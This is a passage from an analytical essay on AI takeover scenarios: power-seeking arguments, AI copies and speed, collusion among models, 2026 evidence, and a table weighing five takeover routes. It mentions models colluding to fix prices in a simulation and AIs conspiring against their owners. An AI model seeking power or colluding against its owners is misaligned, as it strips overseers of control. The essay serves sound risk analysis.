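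Limits could also affect whether an AI tries to gain power at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI's actions could lead to outcome A, B or C, and we don't know which it prefers. Whatever its goal, a position from which it could bring about any of the three is at least as good as any other. If it must choose between a position that offers A or B and one that offers only C, it will prefer the first about two-thirds of the time. If one position offers only A and the other only B, we can't predict which it will prefer. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Keeping an AI far from such a position would make it harder for the AI to seize control and might also give it less reason to try.

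### Where human precedents may fail

Unlike any rival for power that people have faced before, an AI can be copied. A company with enough chips can run a million copies of one good AI engineer, whereas Pizarro had to wait for ships to bring more Spaniards. Estimates of AI's power based on how much individual experts gained may therefore be far too low. But copies share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them. They also run on chips that somebody owns, so their numbers would give an AI power only if it controlled enough chips or the owners let it use them freely.

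Speed has a similar limit. Suppose a new weapons factory needs two years of design work and one year of construction. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as people would finish the design in about a week, but the factory would still take a year to build. Speed is a bigger advantage in hacking, where the AI has little to wait for, and in a crisis, where it could act before a parliament could meet.

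Copies of an AI might also share aims, and so avoid the difficulty of organising that defeated the Soviet engineers. But they would have to keep the same aims while doing different jobs and receiving different instructions. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous if AIs from rival companies also work together. Models have colluded to fix prices in a simulation, but agreeing to overthrow their owners would require far more trust.

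The most important difference from the past is that AI could replace the soldiers, clerks and engineers every ruler has depended on, so history can't show what happens when someone can govern without them. The change would probably be uneven, because AI is already much better at office work than at repairing power lines. Clerks may lose the ability to obstruct a ruler years before electricians do. This difference would be decisive only if machines did enough of the essential jobs that the remaining workers couldn't halt the machines' work by refusing to do their own.

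### Evidence from 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are good evidence that AI gives people more power to destroy, even if they have little skill, but much weaker evidence that it gives them more power to govern, because the attackers stole data and disrupted services without gaining anyone's obedience. Anyone proposing a takeover scenario that relies on hacking still has to explain how the AI would run what it had broken into.

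In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is reassuring about those models but is weak evidence about later ones. It also means that the absence of a takeover so far is poor evidence that institutions could resist a much more capable AI, since they have not yet had to.

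The table sets out the main step in each scenario and the evidence that bears on it most directly.

| Scenario | Required step | Best supporting evidence | Best contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology first | People keep cooperating until machines can replace them throughout industry | A few hundred Spaniards recruited huge armies from people who had their own aims | AI still needs people to make chips, supply power and do repairs |
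| Automated firms | Owners and governments lose the ability to overrule the firms | The East India Company turned commercial wealth into control of Bengal's taxes | Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale, and Ma lost control of the company |
| Mass persuasion | People keep obeying an AI when it costs them a lot | AI beat professional canvassers and elite debaters at changing opinions | Most effects faded, and secret persuasion in everyday use had little effect |
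| A few people seize a state | Machines replace those who could refuse orders, and the AI then escapes the ruler's control | Reluctant soldiers helped to defeat martial law in South Korea, and machines could remove that obstacle | AI can't yet do most of a soldier's physical work |
| Gradual handover | People lose the practical ability to take decisions back | Human partners stopped contributing to the strongest chess programs | Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures |
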